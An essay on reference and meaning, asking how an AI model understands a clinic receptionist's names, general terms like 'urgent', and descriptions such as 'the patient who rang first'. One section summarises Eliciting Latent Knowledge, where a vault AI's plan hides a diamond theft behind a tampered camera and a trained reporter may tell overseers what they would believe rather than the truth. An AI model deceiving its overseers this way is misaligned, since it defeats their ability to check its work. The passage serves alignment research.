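These arguments are mostly about what models write, but it is the receptionist who writes "Cancel Mr Okafor's appointment". She intends to refer to a particular man, and her use of his name traces back to him through his registration at the clinic. So even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that meaning requires intentions, her request has a meaning. "Mr Okafor" already has a referent, and the model only has to find out who it is.

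Suppose the receptionist writes "Ring the patient with the new number". She may want the model to use a new number to ring a patient they have been discussing, or to ring whichever patient has just changed numbers. Her intention settles which reading is correct, and we can check whether the model finds it. The ambiguity doesn't show that the model can't, since people face such sentences too and use the context to understand them.

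Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claims about how models work do carry over to how models read what users write. If a model has no beliefs about what words mean, even unconscious ones, it can't interpret a question about Jackson Heights or a request about Mr Okafor. Their conclusion about outputs needs both premises, but the premise that models lack the relevant attitudes would be enough alone to show that they can't interpret users' words. The evidence about context and word senses makes that premise less secure.

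The octopus argument carries over most directly, because it was about learning what words mean. The model can't need to have met Mr Okafor, since a clerk in another building can cancel his appointment without having met him. A sceptic will say that the clerk has met other patients and kept other appointments, while the model has only text. But the clinic's model, unlike the octopus, has a narrow way of connecting the receptionist's words with things outside the text. When it deletes the Thursday booking, another patient can have the slot, and Mr Okafor will find no appointment if he turns up. This doesn't show that the model understands her, but it does mean that the model isn't only matching strings with strings. The sceptic would also need a separate argument for a model trained on pictures as well as text.

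The externalist replies to the sceptic offer limited help in showing that a model understands what a user means. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, a word's history can give it a referent even if the model can't grasp that history. So "Peano" in a model's output might refer to Peano although the model understands nothing. The same goes for Koch's argument about training, in which he assumes that models have no mental states. Lederman and Mahowald say that a system can produce meaningful text without understanding language, as photocopiers do. A model that resembles a library in this respect could give meaningful replies without understanding the user's requests.

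If a model has thoughts of some kind, externalism can still help explain how they could be about real things. Sceptics sometimes suggest that even if something in the model represents patient 4471, it couldn't be about a real man, because the model has only ever had text about him. But Luke had only one sentence about Peano. If a history was enough to make his belief a belief about Peano, then the history of record 4471, which staff opened when Mr Okafor registered, might be enough to make the model's state a state about Mr Okafor. The referential view needs this answer, but it doesn't show that the model has any such state, which depends on what goes on inside the model.

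The argument from interpretationism also works for reading, perhaps better than it does for writing. Suppose the model finds two Okafors, notices that only one has an appointment on Thursday, and cancels that appointment. We can explain this by saying that the model wanted to do what the receptionist asked and believed she meant the man with the Thursday appointment. If this explanation also predicts what the model would do with different records, an interpretationist should count it as evidence that the model has those beliefs and desires. The explanation fails if the model would have chosen the first Okafor on the list regardless.

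Stone and Stojnić's view is about language, and they make no such claim about what models believe. They note that it is controversial whether chatbots are ever sensitive to people's beliefs or only exploit shallow cues. But they think that a model has to work out which words it is reading, such as whether "racket" is the one for noise, and that models generally do this well. They also show why it is too simple to say that the user determines what the words refer to. Suppose a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. According to Stone and Stojnić, what he said was about Jane, although he meant Mary. To understand him fully, the nurse would have to know both things. The nurse doesn't determine either of them, and nor would the clinic's model if it had received the instruction.

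Even so, reading and writing can't be fully separated, because a good reader sometimes has to ask a question. If two Okafors have appointments on Thursday, the model should write to the receptionist, "Which Mr Okafor?" On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, this question means nothing, and the receptionist only pretends that it does when she replies, "The one born in 1974". But her reply is as meaningful as her request, and it lets the model find the right booking.

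## General terms: when the model sorts things differently from the user

The receptionist's and the model's ideas of Mr Okafor can be quite different and still be about the same man. Such differences matter more with words for kinds and qualities, such as "arthritis" and "urgent", because these words apply to many things, including some that neither party has come across yet. If their ideas of what makes a patient urgent differ, they will probably disagree sooner or later about whether a particular patient is urgent.

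Suppose a doctor is ill on Thursday and the clinic has to reschedule all her patients. The receptionist tells the model, "Move the urgent patients first", so that they get the earliest free slots. The records have no box for "urgent", but the clinic has trained the model on 100 past cases that the receptionist marked as urgent or not, and its grouping matches hers on 98 of them. One exception is Mrs Lund, who felt well but was about to run out of epilepsy tablets. The receptionist marked her urgent, but the model classes her as not urgent. The other is Mr Pratt, who reported chest pain. A doctor had attributed it to a pulled muscle, so the receptionist marked him not urgent, but the model classes him as urgent.

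### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Two people with different ideas of a kind can still mean the same thing by the word for it. In a famous example from 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he, like Prosser's Brown, couldn't tell a beech from an elm. His idea of an elm was the same as his idea of a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Some people can tell the trees apart, and the rest of us use "elm" for whatever those people would call an elm. As in Kripke's account of names, a speaker can rely on others to fix what her word refers to, even if she couldn't single it out herself.

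Putnam's idea of elms was only incomplete, but Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a speaker's idea can also be wrong. He describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it. The patient tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it in his thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be the matter. We would ordinarily say that he believed he had arthritis in his thigh and was mistaken.

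Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. There he says the same words to his doctor, but he isn't talking about arthritis, and what he says may well be true. Since nothing inside the man is different, what he means must depend partly on how the people around him use the word.

The real patient thought he had been wrong about arthritis. This counts against the objection that he meant something of his own by "arthritis", which included a condition in the thigh. If he had, he should have told the doctor that they were talking about different things, and he didn't.

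### Whom a model should defer to

If Burge is right, the model may have an odd idea of urgency and still mean what the receptionist means, as long as it defers to her or to someone else who uses the word as she does. Deferring seems to require intentions, which sceptics say models lack. The philosopher Patrick Butlin offers a criterion that is easier to apply to a machine. The system must be disposed to change its use of a concept to follow expert use. In his example, a medical chatbot has the information that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and a user has a rash where someone drew on him with a marker pen. The chatbot calls the drawing a tattoo, the user corrects it, and from then on it uses the word more narrowly.

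A model that accepts every correction doesn't meet this criterion, though. If a patient tells it that ingrown toenails are urgent and it agrees, it is using "urgent" however the last speaker used it.

We can defer to botanists on "elm", but it is less obvious who the experts on "urgent" are. Suppose the nearby hospitals call a patient urgent if someone must see him within two weeks, while this clinic uses the word for patients who need a doctor the same day. A model that follows the hospitals' usage will misunderstand the receptionist. But if she writes "Mr Hale's arthritis has spread to his thigh", the model would be just as wrong to conclude that this clinic uses "arthritis" for a condition of the thigh.

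These cases differ in how she would respond to correction. She would presumably take back what she said about Mr Hale if someone told her that arthritis affects only joints, but if someone told her about the two weeks, she would say that isn't what "urgent" means here. So the model has to work out whether she herself is deferring to anyone about what the word means, and to whom. Even when she is wrong by the standard she accepts, the model shouldn't discard her idea, because a doctor can still learn from "arthritis in his thigh" where it hurts.

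### Which systems could share our concepts

Deference can't help a system that has no concepts at all. Butlin argues that some text-only systems could have the concepts they need to understand us, and that others couldn't. He uses "language model" more narrowly than most people now do, to mean a system trained only to continue text, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). He uses "chatbot" to mean a program that holds a conversation to get something done. His main example is a future chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and recommends what to do.

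Butlin adopts a theory on which what a system represents depends on the information it needs to do its job. The medical chatbot could hardly do its job without tracking things like a red patch on the user's calf, so we can expect it to represent skin and rashes, even though it only receives words about them. GPT-3's job is to produce a likely continuation of a text, and Butlin thinks it needs only information about words for that. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly, but he thinks a better explanation for this is that it represents which sentences are common, partly because we can expect it to repeat common misconceptions.

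Butlin argues that only the purposes that shaped a system when its makers built or modified it can determine what its parts represent. People can use GPT-3 for medical questions, much as they can stand on a chair to change a light bulb, but on this view such uses don't affect what the model's parts represent.

To have the concept of a rash, a system must also be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent that an ankle is swollen and that a calf is red, it must be able to represent that the calf is swollen and the ankle is red. Butlin expects a good medical chatbot to be able to do this, because it would have to deal with unusual combinations of symptoms and use further questions to test hypotheses it forms, such as that the user has shingles.

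The chatbot would never have had a rash or a headache. Butlin, relying on Putnam and Burge, argues that if someone who can't recognise an elm can still mean elms, a system with only textbook knowledge of headaches may still mean headaches. He points out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English, and he thinks people who can't see can probably understand "red".

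Butlin's reason for excluding language models seems weaker than his reason for including chatbots. A training objective doesn't settle what the trained model does, so GPT-3 might predict text partly by representing what the text is about. It could do this and still repeat misconceptions, since a system could represent both the facts and what people tend to say about them. Butlin admits that a system's function is uncertain evidence of what it represents. The model at the clinic also differs from GPT-3 because its makers went on to train it to do what users ask, so by Butlin's own standard it may count as a chatbot.

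If so, the model's "urgent" could mean the same as the receptionist's. But Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis and still wrongly believed he had arthritis in his thigh. A model could likewise share the receptionist's concept of urgency and still move the wrong patients.

### Wishes about things that may not exist

People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what we want, have also come across this difficulty. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes it using *latent variables*, which are the parts of someone's model of the world that she infers rather than observes directly. Trees and other people's happiness are latent variables, because we infer them from the light and sound that reach us. Most of what we want concerns latent variables. For example, I want other people to be happy, not just look happy to me, and that includes people I will never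 meet.

It seems that an AI system should go by how the world really is, not by what I think of it. But "happy" and "tree" belong to my picture of the world, and some things in my picture may not exist. Suppose I want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system could do for me. The pointers problem is working out which things in the world, or in another agent's picture of it, correspond to the latent variables in mine, and what "correspond" means.

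*The Pointers Problem* also explains why the AI system can't just pick one of the two pictures of the world. If it uses mine, it takes over my mistakes, while its own may be much better at prediction but leave out the things I care about. Learning my wishes from my reactions isn't safe either. Suppose an AI system asks me to rank images of possible worlds, and I rank a world low when its images include news reports of mass graves. The system may conclude that I only mind massacres that get into the news. A model could make the same mistake about the receptionist if it concluded that she wants no complaints from urgent patients.

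### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that contains a diamond and a camera. An AI system runs the vault's defences by predicting what the camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might end with a thief taking the diamond and tampering with the camera so that it shows a picture of the diamond. The system must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the picture. Christiano and colleagues ask how we could train it to report this information.

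The obvious approach is to add a part that answers questions, which they call a *reporter*, and train it on easy cases in which people are sure of the right answer. They describe two reporters that this training might produce:

1. The *direct translator* finds what in the system's picture of the world corresponds to the human idea and reports that. For example, the system may represent what is at every point in space, while people think only of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator checks where the diamond is and sees which of these descriptions fits.
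2. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe if she saw the video, and reports that.

In easy cases the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so training can't distinguish between them. When the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who supply the training answers make a mistake, training favours the simulator because it copies the mistake.

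Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator, and find a possible failure for each. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a model of how people think. But if the system's model of the world is large enough, or different enough from ours, translating from it could be even more complicated than simulating a person. They worry most about systems whose inner workings don't divide into anything we would recognise as concepts.

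At the clinic, the human simulator would mark as urgent the patients the receptionist would mark, given what she saw. This fits her past marks as well as any grouping could, including her mistakes. Suppose she marked Mr Pratt as not urgent, and then his blood test came back and suggested a heart problem. The direct translator would now call him urgent, but the simulator wouldn't. So if the model agreed with her on all 100 cases, it might have learned to predict her marks rather than to identify urgent patients.

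The externalist reply to the sceptics doesn't distinguish between these two reporters. Cappelen and Dever begin with Lucie, who can't get a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. Its makers had trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. Lucie asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness, and Cappelen and Dever first suggest that SmartCredit's causal history does. This is plausible, but a program that assesses credit and a program that predicts what an assessor would write could have the same causal history.

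### When translation is guaranteed

It would help to know when one agent's concepts are sure to have a counterpart in another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about this. They consider two agents who assign the same probabilities to two things they can both observe, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables. They call a latent variable Λ *natural* over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

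1. Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
2. Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. You can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

*Natural Latents*, an earlier post about the idea, gives an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She erases the purple lines from a copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Let X₁ be Alice's picture, X₂ Bob's, and Λ the green lines. If you know the green lines, seeing Alice's purple ones won't help you predict Bob's, so mediation holds. You can read the green lines off either picture, so redundancy holds too.

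Suppose Carol explains the likeness between the pictures by the green lines, and Dan explains it in some other way. Dan's latent variable must also satisfy mediation, so it has to account for everything the two pictures have in common. The green lines are in both pictures, so anyone who knows the value of Dan's variable can work them out. If Dan remembers the whole of Alice's picture, for example, he can find the green lines by ignoring the purple ones. The translation may not work in the other direction, since Carol can't recover Alice's purple lines from the green ones.

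Wentworth and Lorell prove that Carol can be sure her variable is a function of Dan's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" part holds because Dan might use all of X₁ as his latent variable, or all of X₂, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Carol's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately if redundancy requires only that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) be at most some small ε. Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. In the paper's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

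Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, though they still have to find out which word goes with which latent. Chickenpox may come fairly close to being a natural latent. A doctor can usually recognise it from the spots on a child's back or from those on his chest, and once she knows what it is, she can learn much less about one set of spots from the other. "Urgent" meets both conditions poorly. A patient's message or his blood test is often not enough on its own to show whether he is urgent. And because patients can be urgent for such different reasons, even when we know that he is urgent, we could still learn a great deal about the test from the message. The model may still work out what the receptionist means by "urgent", but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

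General terms raise a further question even when the conditions hold. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* opens with the question of what makes the redness of a marker pen the same as the redness of a car, if each is natural over the parts of its own object. This question prompted the theorem that the post proves, but the post doesn't explain how the theorem would answer it.

The theorem about translation also assumes that the agents make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which their predictions are only nearly the same. Two agents consider a line that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would be enough to persuade either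 agent of the other's view, which is very little compared with a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message, and the second's is empty.

This doesn't quite show that people who agree on nearly everything can have unrelated concepts. As the post acknowledges, the two agents' expectations are intuitively very different, and the problem may be how the post measures closeness. Agreement on 98 past cases also isn't the kind of agreement the theorem requires, because it concerns how to sort patients and shows little about what else the receptionist and the model expect of them.

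### Disagreeing about words and disagreeing about facts

If few patients are urgent, a model can agree with the receptionist on 98 out of 100 and still miss a large share of the urgent ones. Suppose the receptionist marked only four of the 100 as urgent, including Mrs Lund. The model also picks four, but has Mr Pratt in place of Mrs Lund, so it misses a quarter of the patients the receptionist most wants moved. The past cases also don't determine how to sort new ones. Ten new patients can be divided into urgent and not urgent in 1,024 ways, and each is compatible with the same verdicts on the first 100.

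To interpret the two exceptions, we need to know what kind of disagreement each one is. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (Allen and Groth, 2025) distinguishes factual disagreements from *metalinguistic* ones, which are about what words mean. A disagreement about whether Sarah is taller than John is factual, but people who all know her height and still disagree about whether she is "tall" may be disagreeing about what the word means.

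They looked for both kinds in disagreements between language models and Wikidata, a large public database of facts. In July 2024 they gave nine models 250 Wikidata entries, each with the opening summary of a related Wikipedia article, and asked whether the entry was true. Another model then read the reasons and judged whether each disagreement was about the meaning of a word. The nine models rejected about 25% of the entries on average, and the judge found a disagreement about meaning in about 10% of all cases, or roughly two in every five rejections.

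One model rejected the entry that James II of England was "followed by" Mary II. It accepted that Mary took his place after his overthrow, but interpreted "followed by" as requiring direct succession. It also rejected the entry that chocolate is "made from" sugar. It accepted that people add sugar to make sweet chocolate, but didn't count this as chocolate being made from sugar. Without the model's reasons, the answer "false" would not have shown that it accepted these facts and differed over what the terms cover.

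This is weak evidence of how common such disagreements are. The models are now old, and the judge was itself a language model whose verdicts nobody checked. It may have mistaken ordinary errors for disagreements about meaning. Allen and Groth present the experiment as a first step towards a benchmark in which people would label the examples. But the experiment does suggest a method, which is to ask each side for its reasons and see whether they still disagree once they describe the case without the disputed word.

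We can try this on the clinic's two exceptions. If the model moves Mr Pratt because of the blood test, which the receptionist hasn't seen, they disagree about whether his heart is in danger. They can still mean the same thing by "urgent", and the disagreement will probably end when she reads the result. If the model has read the doctor's note about the muscle and moves him only because he wrote "chest pain", they may agree on all the facts about him and differ over what "urgent" means.

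Mrs Lund's case looks like a disagreement of the second kind. The receptionist and the model agree that she has no symptoms and that her tablets are about to run out. But the receptionist calls patients urgent if waiting could harm them, while the model seems to call them urgent if they have alarming symptoms. This doesn't prove that they mean different things by "urgent", because Burge's patient and his doctor could also have agreed about where the pain was but disagreed about whether to call it arthritis.

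The model's response to a correction is better evidence. Suppose the receptionist tells it that Mrs Lund is urgent because missed tablets could bring on a seizure. If the model then also moves up a diabetic who feels well but has only one day's insulin left, we have some reason to say that it was deferring to her all along and was wrong about what counts as urgent. If it moves up only Mrs Lund and still sorts everyone else by symptoms, its grouping differs from the receptionist's, and did so even in the 98 cases where they agreed.

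## Instructions: when the user's description decides what counts as compliance

The receptionist and the model can misunderstand each other over "urgent" because they sort patients differently. They can also misunderstand each other when they agree on what every word means. Suppose she writes "Cancel the appointment of the patient who rang first this morning". She is thinking of Mr Okafor, the first patient she spoke to today. But according to the phone log, Mrs Lind rang at 8.02, when a colleague was at the desk, and Mr Okafor rang at 8.06. Both have appointments on Thursday. Whose should the model cancel?

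If the receptionist had only told the model that the patient who rang first can't manage Thursdays, it could have recorded her words, noted that she might mean either of two patients, and waited for more evidence. When she tells it to cancel, it has to choose a booking or do nothing. Before choosing, it has to work out what would count as compliance. The description may be part of what she is asking for, or it may only be her way of identifying the patient.

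### Two ways to use a description

The distinction comes from Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*. A speaker uses a description *attributively* if she wants to say something about whoever or whatever fits it. She uses it *referentially* if she wants to talk about a particular person or thing and chooses the description to get her audience to pick it out. A name or another description would then have done just as well. (Donnellan's referential *use* is something a speaker does with a phrase, while the referential *view* is about what a hearer must do to understand.)

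Suppose we find Smith's body, see how brutal his death was, and say "Smith's murderer is insane" with no idea who did it. This is the attributive use of the description. Later, Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves oddly in the dock, and we say the same words about him. This is the referential use. Now suppose Smith killed himself. We called nobody insane when we found the body, but at the trial we called Jones insane. He could fairly complain that this was false, and we couldn't defend ourselves by saying that he hadn't murdered anyone.

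Donnellan finds the same difference in orders. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table" and has a particular book in mind. If that book is actually beside the table, you can bring it and ask whether it is the one she meant. But suppose instead that she has just heard that somebody put a book on her antique table, where nothing should go. If there is no book on the table, you can't obey her, whatever you bring.

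According to Donnellan, a speaker can believe that a particular person fits a description without using it referentially, and can use it referentially without believing that the person fits it. Suppose a speaker, like everyone else, thinks Jones murdered Smith, but says that Smith's murderer is insane because anyone who killed Smith in that way would have to be. If the murderer turns out to be someone else, and that person is insane, the speaker can still claim to have been right, so he used the description attributively. In Donnellan's other example, someone who wants to see a usurper may ask the usurper's followers "Is the king in his countinghouse?" and refer to the usurper without believing that he is the king.

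So the model has to infer both that the receptionist has Mr Okafor in mind and what she is using the description for. Artificial intelligence researchers took an interest in this long before language models. Kronfeld (1988), in *Donnellan's Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model*, analysed the cognitive structures behind the two uses as a step towards a model of how speakers refer.

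### Kripke's reply

Donnellan thought that how a speaker is using a description depends on her intentions, and that the sentence has only one grammatical structure and one meaning. He admitted that he had no argument for this, only intuitions. Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) explains the two uses by distinguishing the *semantic referent* of a phrase, which is what its meaning picks out on a given occasion, from the *speaker's referent*, which is what the speaker intends to refer to.

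What a speaker refers to can also differ from what her words refer to when she uses a name. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other says he is raking the leaves. The semantic referent of "Jones" is still Jones, but in a clear sense they are talking about Smith. We don't conclude that "Jones" has a second meaning on which it stands for Smith, and Kripke thinks we shouldn't conclude anything like that about descriptions either. In the simple case, a speaker intends to refer to whatever fits her description. In the more complex case, she has a particular thing in mind and believes, perhaps wrongly, that it fits. People would make such mistakes even if they spoke a language in which "the so-and-so", by stipulation, meant only whatever fits. So the fact that English speakers make them doesn't show that English descriptions have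 an extra meaning.

Suppose the receptionist uses "the patient who rang first" only to pick out Mr Okafor. On Donnellan's account, a model that cancels his booking has obeyed the instruction. On Kripke's account, it is more natural to say that she literally asked for Mrs Lind's booking to be cancelled but meant Mr Okafor's. The difference matters for a theory of meaning, but probably not for what the model should do. A good assistant does what she meant, just as it would treat "Can you take Mr Okafor off Thursday?" as a request even though it is literally a question.

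Both accounts assume that she has Mr Okafor in mind. *Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination* contrasts two explanations of what makes this so. On the Determination View, people think about a particular thing by invoking a property that only it has. On the Process View, they think about it because it played the right part in producing the thought, much as we see whichever object our eyes are responding to. Suppose that by the afternoon the receptionist has forgotten everything about the call except her mistaken belief that it was the first, when in fact Mrs Lind's was. On the Determination View, she now has Mrs Lind in mind without realising it. On the Process View, she still has Mr Okafor in mind, because his call led her to write.

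The Process View seems right here, for the same reason that people who wrongly credit Gödel with Schmidt's proof are still thinking of Gödel. Usually, though, the receptionist will remember something else about Mr Okafor, such as what he wanted, and the two views will agree.

### "The patient who rang first"

The instruction's compliance condition depends on how she uses the description:

- **Referential use.** The model complies if and only if it cancels Mr Okafor's appointment.
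- **Attributive use.** The model complies if and only if it cancels the appointment of whichever patient rang before all the others this morning. According to the log, this is Mrs Lind.

The two uses can also fail in different ways. If two patients rang at exactly the same moment, before anyone else, no one fits the description, so the model can't comply on the attributive use but still can on the referential use. Donnellan's example of the referential use is someone who asks whether "the man carrying a walking stick" is the professor of history. If the man is really carrying an umbrella, the question is still about him. If the "man" is a rock, the speaker has referred to the rock, but her question has no straightforward answer. If it was only a trick of the light, she may have referred to nothing. Similarly, the receptionist's caller may turn out to be a salesman, who has no appointment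 to cancel, or the call may have been a recorded message that she remembers as a patient.

To tell which condition applies, we need to know why she wants an appointment cancelled. Her words and the fact that she is thinking of Mr Okafor aren't enough.

Suppose Mr Okafor rang to say that he can't come on Thursday, and Mrs Lind rang to ask about opening hours. The receptionist wants to free Mr Okafor's slot. She mentions when he called only because she can't remember how to spell his name. If someone showed her the log, she would say "Oh, I meant Mr Okafor".

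Suppose instead that a doctor has one free slot on Wednesday, and the clinic has promised it to whichever of the Thursday patients rings first this morning. Whoever gets it no longer needs the Thursday appointment. The receptionist thinks Mr Okafor rang first. She has him in mind just as clearly and writes the same words. But if someone showed her the log, she would say "Oh, then it's Mrs Lind", and she would want Mr Okafor to keep his Thursday appointment.

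Her answer would settle the matter, and the model can look for facts that predict it. For example, the log may record that Mr Okafor asked to cancel, or the clinic's messages may contain the offer of the Wednesday slot. It would also help to know whether Mrs Lind said anything about Thursday.

The model should also check whether the receptionist has made a mistake. Perhaps Mrs Lind rang the pharmacy line, and by "rang first" the receptionist means "was the first to ring the front desk". In that case Mr Okafor fits the description after all, and both conditions require the model to cancel his appointment.

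If a model can tell what a user was referring to despite a mistaken description, it probably doesn't need to correct the instruction before following it. The philosopher P. F. Strawson suggested that we amend statements containing such mistakes and judge the amended version. Donnellan objects that we don't need to amend anything if we already know what the speaker was referring to. He also objects that there is no single amended statement, because any description that picks out the right thing will do, even one the speaker wouldn't accept. For example, "Cancel patient 4471's appointment" and "Cancel the appointment of the patient who rang second" are equally good corrections of the receptionist's instruction. But the second would be a worse way for the model to report what it had done, because the receptionist would have no idea who rang second.

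### What the two views recommend

If the receptionist wants to free Mr Okafor's slot, then on the referential view the model has to identify Mr Okafor. Once it has, the order of the calls no longer matters. The Wednesday offer is harder for this view because the receptionist isn't referring to a particular person. The model has to understand the condition of having rung first, and then find out who meets it. Even a defender of the referential view must require this, and can do so consistently, because the condition is part of what the receptionist said and not just her way of thinking of someone.

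The descriptive view asks the hearer to take account of how the speaker thinks, but this need not favour cancelling Mrs Lind's appointment for every purpose the receptionist might have. Heck's weaker version requires the model to think of the patient in a way that puts it in a position to know whom she means. If she means Mr Okafor, "the patient who rang first" is a very bad way to think of him, because it leads the model to Mrs Lind. "The patient who told her he can't come on Thursday" would be much better. The strict version requires the model to think of him exactly as she does, which it can hardly do once it has read the log.

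Suppose the log is wrong too, and lists Mr Okafor's call first. The model then shares both the receptionist's description and her mistake, and it cancels his appointment, as she wanted. The referential view and the strict descriptive view both imply that it understood her. But her mistake and the error in the log are unrelated, so the model got the right man only by luck. On the weaker version, it presumably didn't know whom she meant.

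The views therefore disagree about whether the model understood her, but not about whose appointment it should cancel. To cancel the right one, the model needs to know her purpose, and it may not have the evidence. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, introduces the *public referent*, which is the thing that publicly available cues indicate the speaker is referring to. In another of Donnellan's examples, a guest at a party looks at someone holding a martini glass and asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but anyone who sees where she is looking can tell whom she means.

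The model has no such view of the receptionist. If the log shows only the times of the calls, the cues the model shares with her point to Mrs Lind, even if she means Mr Okafor. If the log also shows that he can't come on Thursday, they point to him. If the model had only the times and cancelled Mrs Lind's appointment, it would have misinterpreted the receptionist, but her message would be partly to blame.

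### When only the description matters, and when it doesn't

In some instructions, the description is clearly part of the compliance condition. Suppose the clinic sends its patients a questionnaire about their risk of heart disease, and before anyone has returned it, the receptionist writes to the model, "Invite whoever scores highest to see the nurse". She may expect Mr Hale to score highest, but if Mr Reyes does, the model must invite Mr Reyes.

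But she hasn't referred to Mr Reyes. Donnellan imagines someone saying in 1960 that the Republican candidate for president in 1964 would be a conservative. The candidate turned out to be Barry Goldwater, but it would be odd to say that the speaker had been talking about him without knowing it. To comply, the model needs to know how to score the questionnaire, but it doesn't need to know or share any way the receptionist thinks of Mr Reyes. If two patients tie for the top score, it also needs to know whether she has one appointment to fill or wants the nurse to see everyone most at risk.

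In other instructions, the description doesn't affect what counts as compliance. Suppose the receptionist writes "Print a prescription form for the nice lady in record 2207". The number identifies the patient, so the model should print her form even if the notes describe a woman who shouts at the staff.

A model can use a description as evidence of whom the speaker means even when the description isn't part of the compliance condition. If record 2207 belongs to a man, the receptionist has probably mistyped the number. Donnellan says that people normally try to describe correctly what they refer to, because this is normally the best way to get others to recognise it.

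### Requests with no single referent

So far, we have assumed that the receptionist means either a particular person or whoever fits her words. But sometimes a speaker seems to refer to something even though there is no fact about which of several things it is, and nothing has gone wrong. The philosopher Jeffrey King has studied such cases, which he calls *felicitous underspecification*. Imogen Dickie and Zoltán Gendler Szabó discussed some examples in July 2020, on the page for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*.

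In one example, somebody points at a package containing an espresso machine and says "That arrived yesterday". Dickie thinks that she is talking at a level of detail at which we don't have to choose between the package and the machine. If the hearer replies that he has been looking forward to using it, they are talking about the machine from then on, but he hasn't discovered which one she meant all along.

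A speaker can't always leave it open which thing she means. Suppose a lecturer says of her seminar "She's a really good student", without making clear which of several women she means. This remark is defective, even if her colleague only wanted to know whether the seminar was worthwhile. Bill Brewer asked Dickie why the details couldn't be filled in later, as with the remark about the package. Dickie answered that it depends largely on what the speaker says of the thing. The package arrived yesterday if and only if the machine did. But one of the women may be a really good student when another isn't, so the speaker has to do more to show which one she means.

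Dickie takes this as evidence that understanding someone's use of a word like "that" consists in keeping track of something with her. Szabó prefers the traditional view that the aim of conversation is to share knowledge, and explains the defective remark by a further norm that speakers should tell each other more than the bare minimum to keep each other's trust. On either explanation, nothing is wrong with the remark about the package.

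The same goes for some requests. Suppose the receptionist has a leaflet about asthma open on her screen and writes "Send Mrs Lind that leaflet". She might mean the file or the text, which exists in many copies. It makes no difference, since sending the file also sends Mrs Lind the text. If the model asked which she meant, she couldn't say, because there is nothing to remember. But suppose she then writes "Correct the phone number in that leaflet". The model could correct only the file on her screen, or every copy the clinic uses, and these are different jobs. Unless something else in the conversation shows which she wants, this request is defective.

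These examples are awkward for a referential view that requires the hearer to assign the same referent as the speaker. If the receptionist's "that leaflet" has no unique referent, the model has nothing to match, yet it can still understand her. The obvious repair is to require the hearer to leave open whatever the speaker leaves open.

There may also be no fact about whose appointment the receptionist wants cancelled. Suppose the clinic has promised the Wednesday slot to the first caller, and she has already told Mr Okafor on the phone that it is his. She believed he was the first caller, so she has never had to choose between keeping the clinic's promise and keeping her own, and she may not yet have an intention that settles the matter. Unlike with "Send Mrs Lind that leaflet", what the model does here matters a great deal. It can't find the answer by studying her message more closely, because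 she has to make a new decision.

### What the developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

According to Anthropic, Claude should interpret what people ask for "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word may be too literal an answer. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want it to change the content. Claude should also consider the person's deeper goals, and standards they might not think to mention because they seem obvious. For example, a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants to hear about any others it notices, and doesn't want it to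 switch to another programming language.

Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, and ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

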